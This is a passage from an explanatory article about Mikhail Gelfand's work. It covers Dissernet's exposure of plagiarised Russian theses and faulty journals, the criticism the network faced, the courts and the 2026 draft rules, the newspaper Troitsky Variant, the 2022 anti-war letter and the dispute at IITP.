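By 2016 Dissernet had identified about 5,600 suspected plagiarists and published reports on about 1,300 of them. One in nine members of the lower house of parliament was on the list. Zayakin (2022), in *Как возродить институт научной репутации в России*, counted more than 11,000 theses with plagiarism and over 2,000 works with faked data. For about the same time, Teplitsa gives over 20,000 cases of large-scale plagiarism in theses, which is hard to reconcile with Zayakin's count unless it includes something other than theses. By 2025 the database listed about 14,000 people who had copied their theses and more than 40,000 with some form of academic misconduct.

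Only a small share of the people Dissernet caught copying a thesis have lost their degrees. Teplitsa reports 1,606 applications to revoke degrees by 2022 and 832 people stripped of a degree. By 2025 Dissernet listed about 1,700 people who had lost their degrees, roughly 12% of those it had caught.

Gelfand said that the number of theses defended each year in Russia had halved by 2015, though nobody can say how much of the drop was due to Dissernet, and the state was also tightening its rules at the time. He thought a degree was no longer something one could give an official for his birthday along with whisky and caviar. *Some Observations on the Subject of Dissertation Fraud in Russia* (Rostovtsev, 2015) describes a trade in degrees that had become part of the political system. According to the politician Yevgeny Roizman, in the early 2000s a buyer in parliament could become a Candidate of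 Sciences for $10,000 and a Doctor for $25,000.

Gelfand's more practical aim was to close the councils that mass-produced theses. A professor would help a first group of students get degrees with copied work, and some of those students would later do the same for their own students. Dissernet could trace who had copied from whom and follow these chains back to the council where they began.

### From theses to journals

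The same people needed journal articles to qualify for their degrees, and in 2016 Dissernet began to examine the journals. According to its own account in *Troitsky Variant* (2023), it checks whether a journal violates publishing ethics, whether it has printed copied articles, and whether people with cases on Dissernet's site sit on its board.

Volunteers looked at the websites of about 3,000 journals on the VAK list. Roughly a third allowed or required authors to send in a finished review of their own paper. A check of about 30,000 articles found 1,400 cases of copying, repeat publication or false authorship, and by 2023 the total had passed 6,000. Some journals withdrew the articles, but others did nothing, including one with 143 faulty articles.

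Dissernet later found Russian authors who had translated foreign papers and published them as their own, and others who had bought authorship of other people's articles. In 2023 it compared its findings with the ministry's new "white list" of approved journals, which included about 500 Russian ones. Eleven of these had gross violations and another 24 had significant ones. Dissernet welcomed the white list's omission of the worst journals on the VAK list.

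Comparing data tables revealed the strangest cases. One article presented figures for the blood of cows, unchanged, as figures for sheep. Another presented 14-year-old data on breastfeeding women as data on dairy cows. Dissernet had already found theses that replaced meat with chocolate, or geese with calves, and kept all the numbers.

### What the method misses

Copying and error are different faults, and a copied thesis may still contain sound results. The best-known example of an original thesis under attack is the one for which the culture minister Vladimir Medinsky received his doctorate in history. *Russian academics fight back against fraud, plagiarism* (2016) reports that historians considered it a botched job with no academic merit. Dissernet found no plagiarism in it, although it did find some in his earlier thesis in political science. One of Dissernet's coordinators signed the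 request to revoke the doctorate because the work fell below scholarly standards, which is a matter for historians to judge and not something text matching can detect. Medinsky kept the degree. Only the altered data tables involve both faults, since someone who copies data on cows and presents it as data on sheep has also falsified the result.

Dissernet also misses theses that someone else wrote from scratch. Rostovtsev thinks these were less common than copied ones, because sellers have no reason to write anything new if nobody checks their work. If he is right, Dissernet's success should have made original ghostwriting more attractive, but its counts cannot show whether it did. Careful paraphrase is a smaller problem. Dissernet has worked with linguists on a program that detects synonyms and changed word order, but it still concentrates on crude, large-scale copying.

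Dissernet also has to avoid condemning legitimate reuse. Scientists often build a thesis from their own published articles, which the rules allow if they say so. Two people may also have taken the same passage from a third person. The two human checks are meant to catch such cases. Dissernet also publishes the page table, so anyone who suspects a mistake can look up the passages.

The journal ratings depend more on judgement. Ippolitov argued in *Российские научные журналы под лупой «Диссернета»* that their methods were unsound. Some criteria are indeed indirect. For instance, Dissernet treats membership of more than ten editorial boards as a sign of bad faith, though it adds that this means nothing on its own. It also says it is willing to discuss its findings with journals and correct its errors.

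Other critics see politics in the choice of targets. In *Аксиология научного скандала*, Dmitriev read the plagiarism scandal partly as a conflict between groups within the elite. The founders have never fully denied a political motive. Zayakin set out to punish deputies, and Parkhomenko said he wanted to prove that the officials running the country were liars, while others in the network cared only about science. Gelfand conceded that the famous cases had given Dissernet a political reputation, brought pressure on it and ended its contact with the ministry. He said it would have been wiser to spend two years quietly stripping a couple of hundred professors of their degrees before turning to deputies, but then nobody would have heard of Dissernet and it would not have had its volunteers.

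Gelfand's reply explains the choice but does not make it neutral. A political motive does not change whether two pages match, so the objection barely weakens any single finding. It matters more for claims about how common copying is, because the people Dissernet had reason to suspect are not a representative sample of Russian scholars. Politicians are a small part of the total, since the lower house has 450 seats and Dissernet has listed about 14,000 copied theses. Some of the others influence how Russian science is run. T-Invariant's *“Competent” assistants* (2024) reported that more than a tenth of the experts on the ministry's advisory councils had plagiarised or broken academic ethics.

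### The courts and the 2026 draft rules

A finding that survives all these checks can still fail in court. In December 2026 FederalPress reported that Valery Izmalkov, a former official from Chelyabinsk who had lost his Candidate of Sciences degree in a plagiarism case, had sued the ministry and won it back. A court in such a case rules on the ministry's order, which may be unlawful because of a missed deadline or a procedural fault even if every match in the table is real, so his victory does not by itself mean that the thesis was original. The court may also decide that the borrowing was legitimate, in which case the finding was wrong.

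In August 2026 the ministry published draft amendments that would change the rules again, which Parlamentskaya Gazeta (2026) described in *Получить ученую степень станет сложнее*. If a former student lost a degree over plagiarism, falsification or another gross violation, the supervisor could not take on new candidates for five years. The ban would be automatic and would end early if the student got the degree back. Such supervisors already cannot sit on dissertation councils or VAK's expert councils for five years.

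Academics disagreed about the proposal. Experts told Business FM that supervisors would need a way to appeal, and that the risk might put scholars off working with postgraduates. The case for an appeal is strong, because under the draft a supervisor deceived by a student would receive the same ban as one who had sold the thesis.

The draft would also cut the time limit for applications from ten years to six, on VAK's recommendation. The argument is that evidence becomes hard to collect after a decade, but this is weak in plagiarism cases because both texts are usually still in the library. In December 2026 an applicant can challenge a thesis defended as far back as December 2016. Under the new limit, the earliest would be December 2020.

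The shorter limit weakens the ban, because a supervisor faces it only if a student loses a degree, and fewer students now will. Dissernet's 2023 article mentions a professor who supervised 26 of the theses it had flagged. Only two people whose defences he took part in had lost their degrees.

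## Editing a scientists' newspaper and arguing over science policy

Gelfand helps edit *Troitsky Variant*, the newspaper behind the Korchevatel hoax, and has used it to answer Dissernet's critics. The paper is named after Troitsk, a town of physics institutes that is now part of Moscow. It has appeared every two weeks since spring 2008. Its chief editor is the astrophysicist Boris Stern.

### How the newspaper works

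On 11 January 2022 *Troitsky Variant* (2022) listed Gelfand and Ilya Mirmov, a chemical engineer, as its two deputy chief editors. Gelfand was already working with the paper in 2008, but it is unclear when he became deputy. The staff was small. One man, Maksim Borisov, prepared each issue for press, laid it out and read the proofs. The editorial council included Andrei Tsaturyan, who had defended VAK in the paper's 2017 debate about degrees.

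Stern credited Dmitry Zimin and his Dynasty foundation with getting the paper started. Zimin, who died in December 2021, had founded the mobile phone company VimpelCom and spent much of his fortune on science and education. Dynasty closed in 2015, after the justice ministry declared it a "foreign agent", a label for organisations and people that the state considers under foreign influence.

In 2022 the paper printed 2,000 copies of each issue and charged individuals 1,200 roubles for a year's subscription. Even if every copy had gone to a subscriber at that price, subscriptions would have brought in only 2.4 million roubles a year, then about $32,000. The paper also runs an online shop and publishes material from partners.

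The editors told readers that, because of difficulties created by the state, they would have to return any bank transfer from an individual that mentioned "subscription". Readers could instead make a charitable donation of the same amount, and the paper would send them a set of issues as thanks.

The January 2022 issue, for example, had an article on the James Webb space telescope, a sketch of visitors to a zoological museum and a satirical letter signed "Ivan Ekonomov", who poses as a loyal academic. Staff at the Academy's Institute of Philosophy had just protested against an acting director whom officials had unexpectedly appointed, and Ekonomov urged his colleagues to obey their superiors faster. Less than two years later, Gelfand's own institute was in a similar dispute.

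### Gelfand's own articles

In the same issue Gelfand answered two professors who had attacked Dissernet. Igor Matskevich, a lawyer and VAK's chief scientific secretary, had told a conference in September 2021 that Dissernet was a political project that had become even more of a commercial one. He complained that nobody could sue it because it was not a registered organisation, and that this put the people it accused at a disadvantage. He also compared an Academy commission that judged what counted as science to the medieval authorities who burned people for unorthodox ideas.

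The newspaper asked Matskevich what was commercial about Dissernet, whether he knew of anyone who had profited from it, and whether VAK had ever received an application from Dissernet itself rather than from an individual. He replied that Dissernet's website had a banner asking for donations, and that this was not the same as raising money for children's medical treatment. Gelfand agreed, but pointed out that neither was a business. Matskevich did not answer the question about applications.

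Gelfand was right about the money, but the complaint about lawsuits is harder to dismiss. Individuals sign the applications to revoke degrees, so someone is answerable for them. But most people in Dissernet's database have never faced an application. They are only the subject of a published report, and there is no organisation behind it to sue, although Matskevich himself said that some lawyers had found ways round this.

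The other professor, the economist Robert Nizhegorodtsev, went further in a 2020 article, arguing that Dissernet reversed the presumption of innocence by making scholars prove they had done nothing wrong. He put the damage to the Russian economy at at least 281 million roubles and said it had the features of sabotage under Article 281 of the Criminal Code.

Gelfand replied that Nizhegorodtsev had asked Dissernet for help in 2015, when a man dismissed from his laboratory for plagiarism took him to court. Nizhegorodtsev used opinions by Dissernet's experts in the case and wrote about it in *Troitsky Variant*. According to Gelfand, relations soured once it emerged that Nizhegorodtsev, as a member of a VAK expert council, had regularly cleared cheats. A 2019 report by an Academy commission also accused him of defending plagiarism as an acceptable practice. He was a candidate for Academy membership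 at the time and was not elected.

This history shows that Nizhegorodtsev once trusted Dissernet's method, but it does not answer his argument about innocence. A better answer is that the accuser has to produce the matching pages as evidence.

In May 2010 Gelfand wrote about Viktor Petrik, an inventor who promoted water filters with the support of Boris Gryzlov, then speaker of the lower house of parliament. The article described Petrik's clumsy publicity events and the legal action against journalists who had exposed him.

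He also interviews scientists. In January 2022, for a series the paper ran with Skoltech, he talked to Alexander Tsetlin, a zoologist who studies marine worms and directs Moscow State University's White Sea research station. Tsetlin doubted that laboratory biologists got the same physical pleasure from their work as zoologists. Gelfand said even computational biologists did. He had once predicted the function of a bacterial protein, then found the same protein in archaea by a completely different method and got the same answer. He was working in the United States at the time, and he bounced on his chair and yelled, which alarmed the person next to him.

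Tsetlin asked how to find out what an animal eats if nobody can watch it feeding. Gelfand suggested catching it and sequencing the DNA in its gut. Tsetlin replied that this would identify the food but not where or how the animal had caught it.

They also disagreed about students. Tsetlin thought pushing students into research from their first year made them specialise too early. Gelfand objected that starting research early was different from specialising early. Tsetlin answered that it could take five years to master one group of animals, while students now had to collect publications quickly. When Tsetlin mentioned students who told lecturers they didn't need a topic, Gelfand said such students ought to be thrown out.

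### Who should pay for research, and who should judge it

In a December 2015 interview with Vechnaya Molodost, Gelfand said that science is useful simply because it exists. He compared science and society to aphids and ants, which protect the aphids and feed on the sugary liquid they excrete. The comparison suggests that a country that looks after its scientists will get something valuable from them but cannot specify it in advance.

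At the Academy of Sciences' general meeting in May 2010, which *Troitsky Variant* (2010) covered at length, Vladimir Putin, then prime minister, argued that a government has to divide a limited budget. He wanted independent reviews of research institutes, based on simple criteria written by scientists. The government could then move some of a weak institute's money to a stronger one, or close the weak one. He also wanted open competitions to identify the leading groups, and objected to spreading money so thinly that nobody noticed it.

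Yuri Osipov, the Academy's president, replied that falling behind in a field was a reason to catch up, not to close it down. He argued that a country that maintained a wide range of basic research would be ready wherever the next breakthrough came. He wanted scientists to choose the priorities and divide the money. He also said the Academy employed 14% of Russia's researchers and produced 45% of its scientific papers.

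On those figures, an Academy researcher published about five times as much as one elsewhere. This overstates the Academy's advantage, because the others included people in industrial and applied institutes whose job was not to write papers. The figures also do not show which of the Academy's institutes were good, which is what Putin wanted the reviews to establish.

In a unanimous statement, the Academy's physicists complained instead that much of the money for science, particularly from the education ministry, was distributed without proper review by the Academy. They also criticised the Academy's leaders for not defending science actively enough and asked for a special general meeting that October. Osipov said no meeting could take place before December, and another senior academician said an unplanned vote would break the Academy's rules.

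Stern supported the physicists in a front-page editorial. He called the Academy's management archaic and inefficient by world standards, but argued that every other large research organisation in Russia was worse and that plans to replace the Academy with something better were laughable under the circumstances. He concluded that the Academy had to survive, and could do so only by reforming itself, starting with new leaders. Gelfand did not sign the editorial, though his article on Petrik ran in the same issue.

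The Academy got a new president, the physicist Vladimir Fortov, in May 2013. Less than a month later, the government announced the reform that took away its institutes. Ministers argued that scholars should not have to manage buildings and land, and that the Academy should not both run institutes and judge them. The second argument was serious, and Osipov's response to the physicists in 2010 also suggests that the Academy would not have changed quickly without pressure. But the government acted before Fortov had time to try to change it, and the reform gave officials the power over institutes that it took from academicians. Gelfand was deputy director of one of those institutes at the time.

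The Academy's purpose remained unsettled after the reform. In February 2017, *Troitsky Variant* (2017) asked what kind of academy Russia needed and printed answers from four scientists, including the evolutionary biologist Alexey Kondrashov.

### Opposition politics and the 2022 letter

Gelfand was also a member of the Russian Opposition Coordination Council. Opponents of the government elected this 45-member body in October 2012, after a year of street protests over parliamentary and presidential elections. It stopped work a year later, when its term ended. Dissernet began three months after the council's election, so critics who call Dissernet political can cite Gelfand's council membership as well as its choice of targets.

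On 24 February 2022, the day Russia invaded Ukraine, *Troitsky Variant* published an open letter against the war on its website. Gelfand signed it. His name is eleventh, directly after those of ten full members of the Academy of Sciences, but the first names are in order of rank, so his position doesn't show that he helped write the letter. The chief editor, Stern, also signed, as did Mirmov, the other deputy editor, and Borisov, who prepared each issue. Thousands of others signed over the following days.

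The signatories held Russia alone responsible for the war. They wrote that Ukraine did not threaten Russia's security, that events in the Donbas were a pretext, and that the war was unjust and senseless. They demanded an immediate end to the fighting and respect for Ukraine's territorial integrity. As scientists, they also argued that Russia had condemned itself to isolation and that research was unthinkable without colleagues in other countries.

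Some of this isolation came quickly. The Massachusetts Institute of Technology, which had helped set up Skoltech, ended their partnership the next day. CERN, the European particle physics laboratory, stopped cooperating with Russia in November 2024. But the isolation is incomplete, since Russian scientists still publish in international journals.

University heads took the opposite side. On 4 March 2022 the Russian Union of Rectors published an appeal to support the president and the army. The appeal called universities a pillar of the state.

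On 24 March, exactly a month after the letter, the justice ministry added the non-profit organisation that published *Troitsky Variant* to its register of foreign agents. According to *Autonomous Non-Commercial Organization for Publishing the 'Troitsky Variant — Science' Newspaper*, an entry in the database of the human rights group OVD-Info, the reason is unknown. The letter is an obvious possibility, but the timing alone does not prove it. Foreign agents must label what they publish and report regularly on their finances.

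The organisation came off the register on 26 April 2023. The ministry may have changed its mind, but an organisation can also leave the register by closing down. The newspaper, whose legal founder is a separate company called Trovant, carried on. Issue 345 came out on 11 January 2022 and issue 462, with Ilya Belykh's article on AI in science, on 8 September 2026. This matches the paper's usual rate of 25 issues a year, so it does not seem to have missed any.

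### The dispute at IITP

In summer 2023 the Ministry of Science and Higher Education replaced IITP's director, the mathematician Andrei Sobolevsky, with the chemist Maxim Fedorov. Andrei Rostovtsev gives the most detailed account in T-Invariant's *Acting deputy director of IPPI RAS became a scientist with a scandalous reputation* (2024; IPPI is the institute's Russian abbreviation). Rostovtsev worked at IITP and had co-founded Dissernet with Gelfand, so he was a party to the dispute.

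Rostovtsev wrote that staff did not know Fedorov, who promised not to change what was working. Fedorov then made far-reaching changes. Many leading scientists left because they could not work with the new management, and others lost their jobs. The ministry acted within its powers, because the Academy's institutes now answer to it. A department of the Academy had recommended Fedorov, a corresponding member (the rank below full academician).

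In September 2024 Dmitry Repin, a sociologist and university administrator, became acting deputy director. Dissernet had published a report on his Candidate of Sciences thesis in 2019. In October 2023 a dissertation council in Tyumen unanimously recommended revoking the degree, after finding that he had copied almost a third of the text. Repin went to court, arguing that the text in the Russian State Library was not his thesis because its structure did not match the summary submitted for his defence. The court stopped VAK from considering the matter while it heard the case.

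That November IITP elected a new academic council, and Repin became its acting chairman. In *You don't even represent us*, also for T-Invariant, Rostovtsev reported that at least seven people had voted for a candidate who had only two votes in the official count. The chairman of the trade union committee had signed the ballot papers in place of the counting commission that the staff had chosen. Five employees asked for a new election, and one later withdrew.

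The headline of Rostovtsev's article refers to falsification, but he was more careful in the text. The vote was secret, so the claim depends on what voters told their colleagues afterwards, and only some of them were willing to sign. The complaint about the signatures on the ballot papers is more solid, because anyone with access to the papers could check them. Repin was eligible for the council because its rules required only a research degree in some subject, and he had a doctorate.

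IITP dismissed Rostovtsev in May 2025, citing absence from work, according to The New Times' *Founder of the free community «Dissernet» physicist Andrey Rostovtsev was fired* (2025). The order was dated 15 May but ended his employment from 18 February. Rostovtsev, who had worked there since 2014, said he had never had to come in, that his recent papers still named the institute, and that it had stopped paying him a year earlier. He did not reply when the management asked him to explain his absence.

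Russian employers often backdate a dismissal for long absence to the last day the person worked, which makes the earlier date less suspicious. The more important question is whether his contract, or the institute's usual practice, let him work elsewhere. If it did, he had not been absent in the legal sense. The missing salary could support either side. The institute may have stopped paying him because it thought he was no longer working, but then it waited a long time to say so. He was the institute's most cited researcher, and Gelfand was second.

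The new management had already dismissed Gelfand, who had headed a laboratory there in 2022. In November 2024 Moscow's Tushinsky district court ruled his dismissal illegal. This is the only outside judgment on how the new management treated either man. It does not establish a motive, since an employer can lose such a case over procedure.

Under Russian law an employee who wins a case like this is normally entitled to return to the job at once, with back pay. It is unclear whether Gelfand returned, but he kept his professorship at Skoltech.
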